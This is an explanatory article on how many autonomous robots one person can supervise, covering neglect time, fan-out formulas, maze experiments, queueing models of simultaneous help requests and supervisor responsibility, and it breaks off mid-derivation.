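# How many autonomous systems one person can supervise: fan-out, neglect time, queueing models and the limits of a supervisor's responsibility

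## What is being counted when one person supervises many robots?

Human factors engineering, the study of how people and machines work together, includes the question of how many robots, vehicles or drones one person can oversee. When a machine can work for a while without instructions, its supervisor can use that time to attend to other machines. Each machine still needs attention now and then, which limits how many one person can supervise. Estimates of this limit apply to work that people already do. *Attune* (2026), a paper on how robot operators direct their attention, gives sidewalk delivery robots and search-and-rescue robots as examples of machines that people monitor from a distance, with some operators watching camera feeds continuously and others responding to alerts.

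### Supervising and driving

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, gave the term a strict meaning and a broad one. In the strict sense, a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer senses its surroundings, acts on them and corrects its own actions. The broad sense also covers a computer that only condenses data into a display, or that turns a general command into detailed movements without reacting to what happens next. The strict sense is the useful one for counting robots, because a robot that corrects its own actions frees the supervisor to attend to others.

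The name comes from an analogy with the workplace, where a manager gives general directions and the staff work out the details and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy divided the supervisor's job into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary and learning from the experience. They described the work as more intermittent than continuous, and as relying more on thought than on hand and eye. They also noted that one supervisor with one computer may serve many lower-level control systems.

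Driving a robot by hand is different from supervising it. In *Neglect Tolerant Teaming*, Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson (2003) had 32 students guide simulated robots to a series of goals. When the students steered with a joystick, a robot's performance fell to zero after about half a second of neglect, because the robot stopped when they let go of the joystick to use the mouse. A person with two such robots can keep only one of them moving. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood compare a car with a factory robot. A car is almost always moving while its driver steers, and the driver can ignore it for hardly any time, whereas a manufacturing robot may run for days or months after a day of setup.

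### The neglect curve

Most robots that people supervise fall between the car and the factory robot. *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* (Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues, 2001) plots a robot's effectiveness against the amount of neglect. The effectiveness of a hand-driven robot starts high and drops almost vertically as neglect increases. A fully autonomous robot has a flat line, lower down, because it keeps going whatever the supervisor does but can manage fewer kinds of task. The curves for other robots slope between these two. The paper also compares neglect to the signal delay that troubles people who operate machines on the Moon or Mars. A supervisor who turns from robot A to robot B delays the exchange with robot A, though voluntarily.

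To get a number from the curve, someone has to choose a threshold, the lowest acceptable performance. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defined neglect time as the expected time a supervisor can ignore a robot before its performance drops below the threshold, and interaction time as the expected time the supervisor must then spend to bring it back to its peak. Interaction time includes working out what has gone wrong and deciding what to do, as well as giving the command. Performance may keep falling in the meantime, so the supervisor must turn back to the robot before the curve reaches the threshold.

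A toy case shows where the shape comes from. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, imagined a robot that accepts a compass direction, travels that way until it meets a tree or a rock, and then stops and waits. On any single leg of its journey the curve is a step: full speed, then nothing. Over many legs the stops come at different moments, and the average of all those steps is a smooth decline. If *v* is the robot's speed and *T* the time at which it stops, its expected speed after *t* seconds of neglect is

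*E(t) = v × P(T > t)*,

that is, full speed multiplied by the probability that the robot is still moving. Suppose that the stopping times follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 seconds and a standard deviation of 15. A threshold of half speed then gives a neglect time of 60 seconds. A threshold of 90% of full speed gives about 41 seconds, and a threshold of 10% gives about 79. The robot and the terrain are the same in each case. What differs is how much risk of finding the robot at a standstill the supervisor will accept on returning to it.

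### Why one robot has many neglect times

Experiments support the idea that how long a robot can be neglected depends on the performance threshold. In the main study by Crandall and colleagues, 40 students guided simulated robots through mazes. Some robots took joystick commands, some took an instruction for the next junction, and some followed a "script" of waypoints the student had placed on a map. Students worked on a robot for as long as seemed useful. The software then blocked access to it for a set interval, between 5 and 60 seconds depending on the control scheme, while the student did arithmetic or guided a second robot. Performance was the robot's progress towards the goal, as a percentage of the progress it could have made at top speed along the shortest route. In moderately complex mazes, the scripted robots were still performing at about 40% after 30 seconds of neglect, while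 the others were at or near zero. A student could therefore leave a scripted robot for more than half a minute if the threshold was 30%, but not if it was 50%.

Lowering the threshold reduces performance, and the supervisor may also need longer to restore a robot that has slipped further. The ranking of designs can change with the threshold too. When the same team tested a real robot in a condemned building, with eight students who had driven it before, the junction-by-junction scheme reached higher performance than the script but lost it much faster. The robot's estimate of its own position was imprecise, so waypoints on the map did not always match the right places on the floor. In that building, a demanding threshold would favour the junction-by-junction scheme and a lenient one would favour the script.

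The number of robots one person can supervise also depends on the difficulty of the task. Olsen and Wood ran competitions, with cash prizes, in which people searched simulated mazes with up to 18 robots. They recorded activity time, which is how long a robot makes progress after a command, whether or not the supervisor is watching it. For robots that could plan a path around nearby obstacles, mean activity time rose from 14.42 to 24.18 (the paper states no unit) when the share of the maze filled by obstacles fell from 35% to 22%. According to Olsen and Goodrich, the neglect curve depends on the density of obstacles rather than the size of the area, so a larger field with the same spacing of trees and rocks has the same curve.

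A faster robot can be neglected for less time because it reaches its next difficulty sooner. In another of the maze competitions, robots that bounced off obstacles had a mean activity time of 13.54 at the lowest speed setting and 4.04 at a setting five times as high. A designer can therefore lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down. Olsen and Goodrich considered this a very poor choice if the aim is to reach a target quickly, but possibly a good one if the aim is to study the rocks and trees along the way.

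Neglect time also depends on the supervisor's judgement. Olsen and Wood at first measured it with no person involved, by placing a robot at random, giving it a random goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. These times were consistently longer than the times people actually left the robots alone. Videotapes showed people redirecting a robot before it could enter a dead end, and setting it short, safe goals because they did not trust it with longer ones. A neglect time measured without a supervisor is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of how long a supervisor will leave a robot alone. A specification that gives a single figure is of little use to a fleet manager unless it also states the threshold, task, speed and type of user.

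### The assumptions, and an example to carry forward

The basic models of capacity rest on three simplifying assumptions. The first is that the robots are all of one kind, with the same neglect time and interaction time. The second is that their tasks are independent, which for Crandall and colleagues meant that no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. The third is that the supervisor solves one problem at a time, so robot B is neglected while the supervisor attends to robot A.

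The first assumption is the easiest to relax. In a mixed team, each robot's neglect time must still be long enough for the supervisor to deal with all the others. The independence assumption fails more easily. Crandall and colleagues asked 24 people to run three robots each, in a search where any robot could collect any goal. In the most complex mazes, with the robots that needed the most guidance, people performed well above the model's predictions. They had placed the robots in different regions and attended only to whichever one was near a new goal. Dependence can also reduce performance. Robots that start from the same corner get in each other's way, and crowding then limits the team before the supervisor's attention does.

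In a simple hypothetical fleet that meets all the assumptions, each robot works alone for 9 minutes on average, then stops, signals, and needs 1 minute of a supervisor's help before it can go on. One robot may stop after 2 minutes and another may run for 20. Because the robots work at full performance until they stop, any threshold above zero gives the same neglect time. If no robot ever has to wait, each takes up a tenth of the supervisor's time, and the usual fan-out formula, (neglect time / interaction time) + 1, gives a limit of ten robots.

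Some robots in current research need less attention. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots that learn manual tasks with occasional human takeovers, timed a single robot on four tasks and found between 21 and 45 seconds of intervention in runs that lasted from 1,030 to 2,472 seconds. The study calculated that ten such robots would occupy one person for 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It did not run ten robots, and it cautions that the averages do not limit how many alerts arrive together or how long a robot waits. The same caution applies to the fleet in the example.

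### Output, performance and timely help

"How many can one person supervise?" can be a question about output, in which case the answer is the number beyond which another robot adds nothing to the work done. Olsen and Goodrich proposed finding this number by adding robots until the team's results stop improving. They noted that the task may set the limit before the supervisor does, since a search for two targets has no use for a third robot. *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues, 2013), whose computer model draws on a literature review, describes diminishing gains as the number of vehicles grows, and eventually a loss. In the example fleet, a supervisor who never pauses can help one robot a minute, and each minute of help lets a robot work for 9 minutes on average. Over the long run, then, an average of no more than nine robots can be working at a time, however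 many the company buys.

The question can also be how many robots stay above the threshold. Olsen and Goodrich measured this by giving a person more robots than anyone could use and counting, at regular intervals, how many were performing acceptably. This count can differ widely from the number assigned. If a tireless supervisor had twenty of the example robots, about nine would be working at any moment, one would be receiving help and ten would be idle, yet an employer could truthfully report that one person was supervising twenty robots.

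Neither figure measures whether help arrives in time to prevent harm. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, argued that predictions of controller capacity for drones have to model the time vehicles spend waiting, since the waits could lead to system failure. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, warned that failing to attend to urgent tasks promptly can be catastrophic in time-critical systems. The relevant quantity is timely-response capacity, the largest number of robots for which the supervisor answers a stated share of requests before a stated deadline.

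The deadline for helping a stopped robot depends on its surroundings, and it can move the number one person can supervise far above or below ten. Suppose that help always takes one minute and that robots receive it in the order they stop. If a stopped delivery robot blocks a kerb ramp and endangers someone within 30 seconds, two robots are too many for a supervisor who must never be late, because the second may stop just after the first. If a stopped robot in a locked warehouse does no harm for an hour, sixty robots would all get help in time, though most of them would stand still for most of the day.

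### Three kinds of responsibility

Engineers often use "responsibility" to mean who is performing a task at a given moment, the person or the automation. Disputes after an accident are about causal, moral or legal responsibility. A supervisor is causally responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped cause it. A supervisor is morally responsible if they deserve blame or credit for the outcome, given what they knew and were able to do. Someone is legally responsible if the law makes them answer for the outcome, through punishment, compensation or some other duty. This can apply to an employer or a manufacturer as well as the supervisor.

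All of these attach to particular events, such as one robot that stopped on one ramp, so they depend more on timely help than on output or average performance. A fleet can do very well on both of those measures on a day when one request goes unanswered for too long and a person gets hurt. To judge the supervisor, an investigator needs to know whether help could have reached that robot before the harm occurred. If the supervisor was busy with another robot that whole time, working harder would not have changed the result. Helping the robots in a different order or having a smaller fleet might have, though the supervisor may have had no say in the fleet's size.

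## How is fan-out calculated, and how well does it fit what people do?

Olsen and Goodrich introduced fan-out in 2003 as one of several measures for comparing designs. They started with the fraction of a supervisor's time that a single robot takes up, which they called robot attention demand. They then used two steps to get from that fraction to the number of robots one person can supervise.

### From attention demand to a number of robots

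Picture the robot's work as a repeating cycle. The supervisor spends an interaction time, *IT*, getting the robot going, and then leaves it alone for its neglect time, *NT*. The robot's share of the supervisor's time is

*attention demand = IT / (IT + NT)*.

A robot under joystick control has almost no neglect time, so its attention demand is close to 1. In the example fleet, where each robot needs 1 minute of help and then works for 9, attention demand is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. Olsen and Goodrich call the remaining 0.9 free time.

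If the robots are all alike, each takes the same share, and the supervisor can add robots until the shares reach 1. Fan-out is therefore the inverse of attention demand:

*fan-out = 1 / attention demand = (IT + NT) / IT = NT / IT + 1*.

For the example fleet, the result is ten. Crandall and colleagues explain the same formula with a drawing in which one robot's neglect time is a strip, and the supervisor fits interactions with other robots into it. Three interactions fit, so the supervisor can manage those three robots and the original one, which is the "plus one" in the formula, for a total of four. The drawing also shows why fractions are rounded down. If the neglect time were 9.5 minutes, the formula would give 10.5, but only nine whole interactions would fit, so the answer would still be ten.

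The formula assumes that each robot needs help just when the supervisor is free, so it has no term for waiting. If robots sometimes have to wait, ten may be too high or too low, depending on the consequences of the delay. Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, a study of soccer-playing humanoids, that the formula also assumes the supervisor moves from robot to robot in sequence and never answers a false alarm.

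Because fan-out depends on the ratio of neglect time to interaction time, halving the interaction time helps as much as doubling the neglect time. Either change would raise the example fleet's fan-out from 10 to 19. In practice, a designer can seldom change one without changing the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagined a robot that takes its orders as statements in formal logic. It might complete a long job unaided, but writing the orders could take so long that attention demand rose. If the example robots worked for 18 minutes at a time but took 3 minutes to instruct, fan-out would fall to 7.

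Interaction time also depends on the size of the fleet. Olsen and Goodrich split it into four parts: choosing which robot to help, understanding that robot's situation, planning what it should do, and turning the plan into a command. Planning depends mostly on the task and the robot's intelligence, but choosing a robot and understanding its situation both take more work as the number of robots grows. They thought that understanding each new situation was probably the largest contributor to an upper limit on fan-out, however capable the robots. Suppose the supervisor of the example fleet needs an extra 3 seconds per interaction for each other robot. With seven robots, the six interactions that have to fit into one neglect time take 7.8 minutes. With eight robots, the seven interactions take 9.45 minutes, which is longer than the neglect time, so the limit falls from ten robots to seven.

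Because fan-out is the inverse of attention demand, researchers can estimate it using a single robot. *Plan or not* (2014), a study of people guiding robots in a search-and-rescue task, estimated attention demand from the share of time that participants gave to the robot while they also had puzzles to solve. It reported a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not, which correspond to attention demands of about 43% and 60%. Planning therefore freed some of the participants' time, but these figures don't establish whether a participant could have run two planning robots, because solving a puzzle does not require keeping a second robot's situation in mind.

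### The version with activity time

A year later, Olsen and Wood published a slightly different formula:

*fan-out = activity time / interaction time*.

Activity time includes any progress the robot makes while the supervisor is still attending to it. Olsen and Wood call the share of the interaction time during which the robot is also working the overlap, *O*, and write

*activity time = O × IT + NT*.

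Dividing by the interaction time gives a fan-out of *O + NT / IT*. The 2003 formula has 1 in place of the overlap *O*, so the two agree only if the robot keeps working the whole time it is being helped. A car has an overlap of 1 and almost no neglect time, so both formulas give one car per driver. A factory robot does no work while someone sets it up, so its overlap is 0.

The robots in the example fleet stand still while they get help, so their activity time is 9 minutes and their fan-out under the later formula is nine. This is also the largest average number of robots that one supervisor can keep working. The earlier formula also counts the robot that the supervisor is helping. The difference hardly matters when neglect times are long, but if a robot needs a minute of help for every minute of work, the earlier formula gives two robots instead of one.

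Olsen and Wood switched to activity time because the neglect times they had measured without a supervisor did not fit their formula. Cautious people left the robots alone for shorter periods. The researchers also had no good measure of how much a robot's activity overlapped with the supervisor's attention to it. Overestimating neglect time leads to an overestimate of fan-out. If the example robots could run for 9 minutes but supervisors always redirected them after 6, the 2003 formula would give a fan-out of ten, when a supervisor could handle only seven in practice.

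Activity time avoids the problem because researchers record it while people are running the robots, so it already includes the operators' caution. A manufacturer can test how far a robot gets unaided, but it has to watch supervisors use the actual controls to learn the robot's activity time.

### Races through simulated mazes

Olsen and Wood tested their formula with simulated robots that searched mazes for targets. The supervisor set the goal for every type of robot in the same way, by dragging a square across the screen. A "simple" robot headed straight for its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. A "bounce" robot glanced off obstacles and kept trying to get closer, but it never backed up, so dead ends trapped it. A "plan" robot could see every obstacle within a certain radius and calculated the shortest path to the reachable point nearest its goal, which got it out of small dead ends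 but not large ones.

The first volunteers worked alone for a fee, and some made little effort. Their fan-out was often low, even though videotapes showed that they could easily have done better. Olsen and Wood then had eight people race for cash prizes at identical workstations, and fan-out was much higher and more uniform. Fan-out measured this way partly depends on how hard people try, so results from a race are probably a poor guide to what people can sustain over a working shift.

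In the first competition, each of the eight people ran eight races, two with simple robots and three with each of the other types, for 64 races in all. Each race had 18 robots and ten targets, and obstacles filled 35% of the maze. People could not see areas that no robot had visited. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots that were moving. The second competition repeated the first with 22% obstacles. The third went back to 35% but cut the screen resolution from 1600 by 1200 to 800 by 600, so people had to scroll to see the whole maze. The last three columns of the table give interaction effort, which Olsen and Wood calculated by dividing activity time by fan-out.

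| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Fan-out, 35% with scrolling | Effort, 35% obstacles | Effort, 22% obstacles | Effort, 35% with scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 | 3.06 | 2.88 | 4.48 |
| Bounce | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 | 2.77 | 3.38 | 3.47 |
| Plan | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 | 2.88 | 2.69 | 3.63 |

Fan-out depended heavily on the robots' ability. People kept about three and a half times as many planning robots moving as simple ones in the denser mazes, and almost five times as many in the more open mazes. Removing obstacles raised fan-out by 78% for the planning robots, but only by 26% for the simple ones and 14% for the ones that bounced. Scrolling reduced fan-out by 16% to 23% with the same kinds of robots and mazes, so a poor display can cancel part of the gain from better robots.

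These averages do not show how the number of moving robots rises and falls within each run. In 18 earlier runs with planning robots, people took some time to get many robots moving, and the number then fell as they found the targets and had less left to search. A fan-out of 5.11 therefore does not mean that five robots were moving throughout.

In a fourth competition Olsen and Wood changed only the speed of the robots, using the mazes and the display of the first. Fan-out fell as the robots got faster:

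| Speed setting | Simple: fan-out | Simple: effort | Bounce: fan-out | Bounce: effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.54 | 3.05 | 4.44 | 3.51 |
| 6 | 1.21 | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.10 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 3.67 | 1.97 | 2.94 |
| 12 | not tested | not tested | 1.82 | 2.51 |
| 15 | not tested | not tested | 1.62 | 2.53 |

With the fastest simple robots, fan-out fell to 0.89, so people could not keep even one robot moving all the time. The 2003 formula cannot give a value below 1, because it adds one to a ratio that is never negative.

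### Did the races validate the formula?

Olsen and Wood could not measure interaction time separately to check the formula, because most of an interaction takes place in the supervisor's head. Instead, they rearranged the formula to calculate interaction effort. They call it "effort" because they claim only that it is a scale for comparing interfaces, not an exact time. They then tested whether it stayed constant across three types of robot. All three had the same controls, so each should have required the same effort if the formula held.

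In the first two competitions, a statistical test found no significant difference between the types of robot, which Olsen and Wood took as support. This support is weak, because failing to detect a difference among eight people does little to show that none exists. In the more open mazes, effort was about a quarter higher for the robots that bounced than for those that planned.

The way they measured the two quantities weakens it further. If a supervisor gives *K* commands during a run of length *T*, and each is followed by activity lasting *AT* on average, the robots are active for a total of *K × AT*, and the average number in motion is *K × AT / T*. Dividing *AT* by that number gives *T / K*, the average time between commands. This follows from arithmetic, whether or not interaction time is what limits the supervisor. An interaction effort of about 3 means that people gave a command roughly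 every three units of time, and its near constancy means that they gave commands at much the same rate whichever robots they had.

That steady pace is useful to know, because if supervisors give commands at a fixed rate, a robot that does twice as much with each command will double the number of robots in motion. But the gap between two commands may include watching, hesitating or resting as well as solving a robot's problem, and the calculation cannot separate them. Engineers can still use interaction effort to compare two displays, as Olsen and Wood intended, but employers cannot use it to measure how much time a robot needs from a person.

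The pace was also less steady in the later competitions. With scrolling, which made the display worse, effort rose as expected for every type of robot, but by 46% for the simple robots and only about 25% for the others. Olsen and Wood explained that supervisors with a fan-out close to 1 are absorbed in a single robot and spend their time entering commands, with little planning. In the speed test, effort for the robots that bounced fell from 3.51 to about 2.5 as the robots got faster. Olsen and Wood attributed this to the work of monitoring robots and switching between them, which shrinks when fewer robots are active. The figures would look the same if people simply hurried when robots stopped more often. Olsen and Wood concluded that the formula accounts for many of the effects but misses some of the complexity, particularly when fan-out is very low.

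The simulated robots never crashed, fell into a hole or ran into each other. At worst, a neglected robot in the mazes stood still. Olsen and Wood acknowledged the lack of danger and expected that real danwould make people trust their robots less, which would shorten activity times without affecting the formula. Danger may also make people watch a robot for longer before they turn to the next one, which would increase the interaction effort calculated with the formula even though the controls had not changed. Fan-out counts the robots in motion, so a robot that stops safely and one that has knocked someone over reduce it by the same amount.

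### Predicting a team from one robot

Researchers can find the limit by adding robots until the team's results stop improving, but this takes many trials. If the limit probably lies between 4 and 12 robots, they have to test a range of team sizes with enough people at each, and Olsen and Wood estimated that a realistic task takes from 20 minutes to several hours. Crandall and colleagues looked for a way to predict the result from measurements on individual robots.

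The secondary tasks in their trials, arithmetic or a second robot, kept the supervisor away from a robot for a set time. The trials gave them the neglect curve and a second curve that shows how performance recovers after the supervisor returns. They read the neglect time from the neglect curve at a chosen threshold, and took the interaction time to be the average time people spent on a robot after neglecting it for that long.

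People gave the commands in these trials, so the neglect times reflect the kind of goals people set. The software decided when the supervisor came back to a robot, so the times do not reflect when a supervisor would choose to do so. The method therefore leaves out one of the habits that had spoiled Olsen and Wood's first measurements, returning to a robot that is still doing well.

Crandall and colleagues also turned the condition for mixed teams into a test. A team is feasible, in their sense, if for every robot *i*

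*NTᵢ ≥ the sum of the interaction times of all the other robots*.

With identical robots, this test reduces to the fan-out formula. Suppose a supervisor has three of the example robots and an inspection robot that works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of help. The other robots take up 6 minutes between visits to an example robot, which can work alone for 9, and 3 minutes between visits to the inspection robot, which can work alone for 20, so the team is feasible. With a second inspection robot, the others take up 10 minutes between visits to an example robot, which is longer than it can work alone, so the team fails the test.

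That verdict is too strict. The five robots would take up only about 63% of the supervisor's time, and the supervisor can serve them all by helping the three example robots and one inspection robot, then the three example robots and the other inspection robot, and repeating this cycle. Each example robot is then alone for 6 minutes at a time and each inspection robot for 10. The team fails the test because the test allows every robot just one visit per round, although robots with long neglect times can safely miss a round. Passing therefore shows that a team is manageable in theory, but a team that fails may still be manageable if the supervisor changes the order of visits.

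To see how well such measurements predict a team's results, the researchers trained 13 people on two methods of guiding a robot. In one, the person told the robot what to do at the next junction. In the other, the person picked a region, and the robot planned its own route there and explored. From these trials, the researchers predicted how long a team of three robots would take to collect nine goals, for each of the four mixes of the two methods and at three levels of maze complexity. Then 24 other people ran the teams. Predicted and observed times agreed closely, except in the most complex mazes, where people with the robots that needed more guidance finished faster than predicted by stationing them in different regions.

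Even there, the model ranked the mixes in almost the same order as the results. Its errors were also informative, because the teams that beat the prediction were those for which it implied that a third robot would add nothing. This makes the method a reasonable way to choose between designs. The experiment did not test whether the fan-out formula predicts the most robots one person can supervise, because every team had three robots and nobody added more until the supervisor could no longer cope.

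### What the robot can do and what the supervisor thinks it can do

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) revises the formula, starting from the problem Olsen and Wood had with neglect time. It argues that neglect time mixes how long a robot can work by itself with how long a person estimates that it can. The first depends on the robot and its task, and the second depends on the supervisor. Goodrich, who helped devise the original formula, is one of the paper's four authors.

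In their model, the robot's ability sets an upper bound, the potential fan-out. The fan-out a supervisor achieves falls further below this bound as their estimate of that ability becomes less accurate. A variant of the example fleet shows why errors in either direction matter. Suppose ten robots each work for exactly 9 minutes after a command and no longer signal when they stop. A supervisor who judges this time correctly returns to each robot as it stops and keeps nine working. One who believes the robots need new orders after 4 minutes keeps returning to the same five, so four are working at any moment and the other five are unused. One who believes they can run for 15 minutes leaves each robot idle for 6 minutes of every 16, so on average fewer than six are working. The 2003 formula, applied to the robots' true abilities, gives a fan-out of ten in all three cases.

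To test the idea, researchers have to know what the supervisor believes. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes two simulations modelled on escape rooms. In the first, the player directs robots one at a time to fetch coloured keys and carry them to locks, and during each interaction estimates how long that robot will work alone. The player cannot track the robots continuously afterwards. The overall view shows only the paths expected from the player's own estimates, with timers counting down to when the player expects each robot to finish. Because the robots travel in straight lines at a known speed, the researchers can calculate how long each one can actually work alone.

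The second simulation has walls, other traffic and lists of tasks, which make the true figure harder to get. If the player interrupts a robot, the researchers estimate the figure by adding the time the robot had already worked to the time it would have needed to finish its planned path without a detour. They note that this estimate may need correcting when heavy traffic forces frequent route changes. Both simulations record how many robots are active (every second in the first), and the researchers compare that number with the models' predictions.

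*Fan-Out Revisited* reports that the two most common earlier models overestimated fan-out and that the new model was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) confirmed the improvement in a new test setting. It also found that, after calibration for measurement error, the new model stays within a bound and the earlier models do not. Perkins's doctoral dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), reports the same advantage across three successive experiments. Perkins concludes that the number of robots a person can run depends on how well the person's pattern of attention matches the robots' ability, and not on autonomy alone.

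The evidence comes from one research group and its collaborators, and the escape-room simulations suit the theory better than most workplaces would, because supervisors do not normally state how long they expect a robot to manage alone, and few have timers to remind them. The simulations also count any activity as acceptable performance, so a robot carrying the wrong key still adds to fan-out. The overestimates agree with what Olsen and Wood saw on their videotapes twenty years earlier. Crandall and colleagues found the opposite in the hardest mazes, but their robots could do each other's work, which the formula excludes.

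If the revision is right, making robots more capable does not by itself increase the number one person can supervise. A supervisor who has not learned what a robot can do will keep checking it as often as before, and may gain more from an hour of practice than from better software. An employer who sizes a fleet by how long the robots worked unattended in tests is using the potential fan-out, which supervisors reach only if they judge every robot correctly.

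## What happens when several robots need help at once?

Even a supervisor who judges every robot correctly will sometimes find two of them stopped at once. The fan-out formula doesn't account for this because it uses averages. In the example fleet, where each robot works for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, ten robots fill the supervisor's time exactly if one stops every minute. A robot that stops half a minute early has to wait because the supervisor is still helping the previous one. If it stops half a minute late, the supervisor is idle for that half minute and can't use it later. Early and late stops therefore don't cancel out, and a supervisor with ten robots has no spare time to catch up.

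In *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control*, Mau and Dolan (2006) objected that the method of Crandall and colleagues uses average neglect and interaction times, although real times vary. Requests will therefore overlap, and in the worst case every robot needs help at the same moment. Engineers need a model of the queue to estimate how much overlap to expect.

### The mechanic and the machines

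Factories had the same problem long before anyone supervised robots. When one mechanic looks after several machines, a machine that breaks down while the mechanic is repairing another has to wait. Statisticians were studying this problem by the early 1950s and called it machine interference. Sztrik (2001), in *Finite-Source Queueing Systems and their Applications*, gives other examples with the same structure, such as coal trains that share one unloader and computer terminals that share one processor.

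All of these are finite-source queues, in which a fixed number of customers alternate between being away and needing the one server. New customers keep arriving at a shop however many are already waiting, but in a fleet of ten robots, each one that joins the queue leaves one fewer that could still stop. The queue can never hold more than ten robots, however overloaded the supervisor is.

The basic model assumes that each working robot may stop at any moment, independently of the others, and that a robot that has worked for 8 minutes is as likely to stop in the next minute as one that has just restarted. Working times therefore follow an exponential distribution. Help times are exponential too, so if the mean is 1 minute, 63% of problems take less than a minute and 5% take more than three. The supervisor helps one robot at a time, in the order they stopped, and always works at the same speed,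 although real supervisors may speed up or slow down with the load.

### How the model works

Let *N* be the number of robots, *NT* the mean neglect time, *IT* the mean interaction time and *r* the ratio *IT / NT*. When *n* robots are stopped, the other *N − n* are working, so another one stops at an average rate of *(N − n) / NT* per minute. The supervisor finishes helping robots at a rate of *1 / IT*. Over a long period, the number of stopped robots must rise from *n* to *n + 1* as often as it falls back again. If *Pₙ* is the share of time during which exactly *n* robots are stopped, then

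*Pₙ × (N − n) / NT = Pₙ₊₁ / IT*, so *Pₙ₊₁ = (N − n) × r × Pₙ*.

Applying this step repeatedly from *n* = 0 gives

*Pₙ = [N! / (N − n)!] × rⁿ × P₀*,

where *N!* is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *N*. The shares must add up to 1, which fixes *P₀*.

For five of the example robots, *r* is 1/9, and the successive values of *Pₙ / P₀* are 1, 0.556, 0.247, 0.082, 0.018 and 0.002. They add up to 1.905, so *P₀* is 1 / 1.905, or 0.525. All five robots are working 52% of the time, exactly one is stopped 29% of the time, and two or more are stopped 18% of the time. The supervisor is busy whenever at least one robot is stopped, so

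*utilisation = U = 1 − P₀*,

which is 48% here.

The mean wait follows from counting completed jobs. Each robot goes through a cycle of working, waiting for a mean time *W* and receiving help, so the fleet completes *N / (NT + W + IT)* cycles per minute. The supervisor completes *U / IT* jobs per minute. These must be equal, which gives

*W = N × IT / U − NT − IT*.

With five robots the mean wait is 5 / 0.4751 − 10, or about 0.52 minutes.

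A deadline requires one more step, because the mean doesn't show how many robots wait much longer than average. A robot that has just stopped cannot already be in the queue. According to Sztrik, it finds the other robots in the same mix of states as an observer would find a separate fleet with one robot fewer. If it finds *k* robots stopped, it must wait for *k* jobs to finish. One of those is already under way, but with exponential times the rest of a job has the same distribution as a whole one. Therefore

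*P(wait > t) = Q₁ × S₁ + Q₂ × S₂ + … + Q₍N₋₁₎ × S₍N₋₁₎*,

where *Qₖ* is the share of time during which a fleet of *N − 1* has *k* robots stopped, and *Sₖ* is the probability that *k* jobs together last longer than *t*:

*Sₖ = e^(−t/IT) × [1 + t/IT + … + (t/IT)^(k−1) / (k−1)!]*.

When one of three robots stops, exactly one of the others is already stopped with probability 0.178, and both are with probability 0.020. One job takes more than 2 minutes with probability 0.135, and two jobs take more than 2 minutes in total with probability 0.406. The share of requests that wait past a 2-minute deadline is therefore 0.178 × 0.135 + 0.020 × 0.406, or 3.2%.

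### The example fleet at different sizes

The same calculation for other fleet sizes gives these figures:

| Robots | Supervisor busy | Robots working, on average | Mean wait, minutes | Requests that wait over 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 2.6 | 0.2 | 3% |
| 4 | 39% | 3.5 | 0.4 | 6% |
| 5 | 48% | 4.3 | 0.5 | 9% |
| 10 | 83% | 7.5 | 2.0 | 39% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 9.0 | 10.0 | 98% |

With five robots, the supervisor is free more than half of the time, yet 39% of requests come while another robot is stopped. With ten, the number given by the fan-out formula, a robot waits on average twice as long as the help itself takes, and two in five requests wait more than 2 minutes. The supervisor is still idle for about ten minutes in every hour, so an employer who looked only at working time would conclude that the supervisor could handle another robot or two.

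Going from ten robots to twenty adds only 1.5 working robots on average and makes the mean wait five times as long. With about fifteen robots, the supervisor is busy 98% of the time and the mean wait is 5.3 minutes. With twenty, the supervisor's utilisation rises by only two percentage points, but the mean wait almost doubles.

In the example fleet, a supervisor who must take up 95% of requests within 2 minutes can handle at most three robots, because with a fourth, 5.7% of requests miss the deadline. To meet that standard, the employer has to pay a supervisor who is free 71% of the time.

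The result depends heavily on the standard. With the deadline still at 2 minutes, a supervisor can have five robots if 90% of requests must meet it, but only one if 99% must. The deadline matters just as much when the share stays at 95%:

| Deadline for taking up 95% of requests | Timely-response capacity |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1 robot |
| 1 minute | 2 robots |
| 2 minutes | 3 robots |
| 5 minutes | 8 robots |
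| 10 minutes | 13 robots |

Fan-out is ten in every row. Ten robots are far too many for one person to supervise if a stopped robot blocks a road, but slightly fewer than one person could supervise if a stopped robot can safely wait 10 minutes.

### Fan-out as a crossing point

Fan-out does have a precise meaning within the queueing model. Imagine a graph of the average number of working robots against the size of the fleet. If no robot ever had to wait, each would work for 9 minutes out of every 10, and output would rise along the line *0.9 × N*. If the supervisor never had to pause, output would stay at nine working robots whatever the size of the fleet. In general, the two lines meet where

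*N × NT / (NT + IT) = NT / IT*, that is, at *N = NT / IT + 1*,

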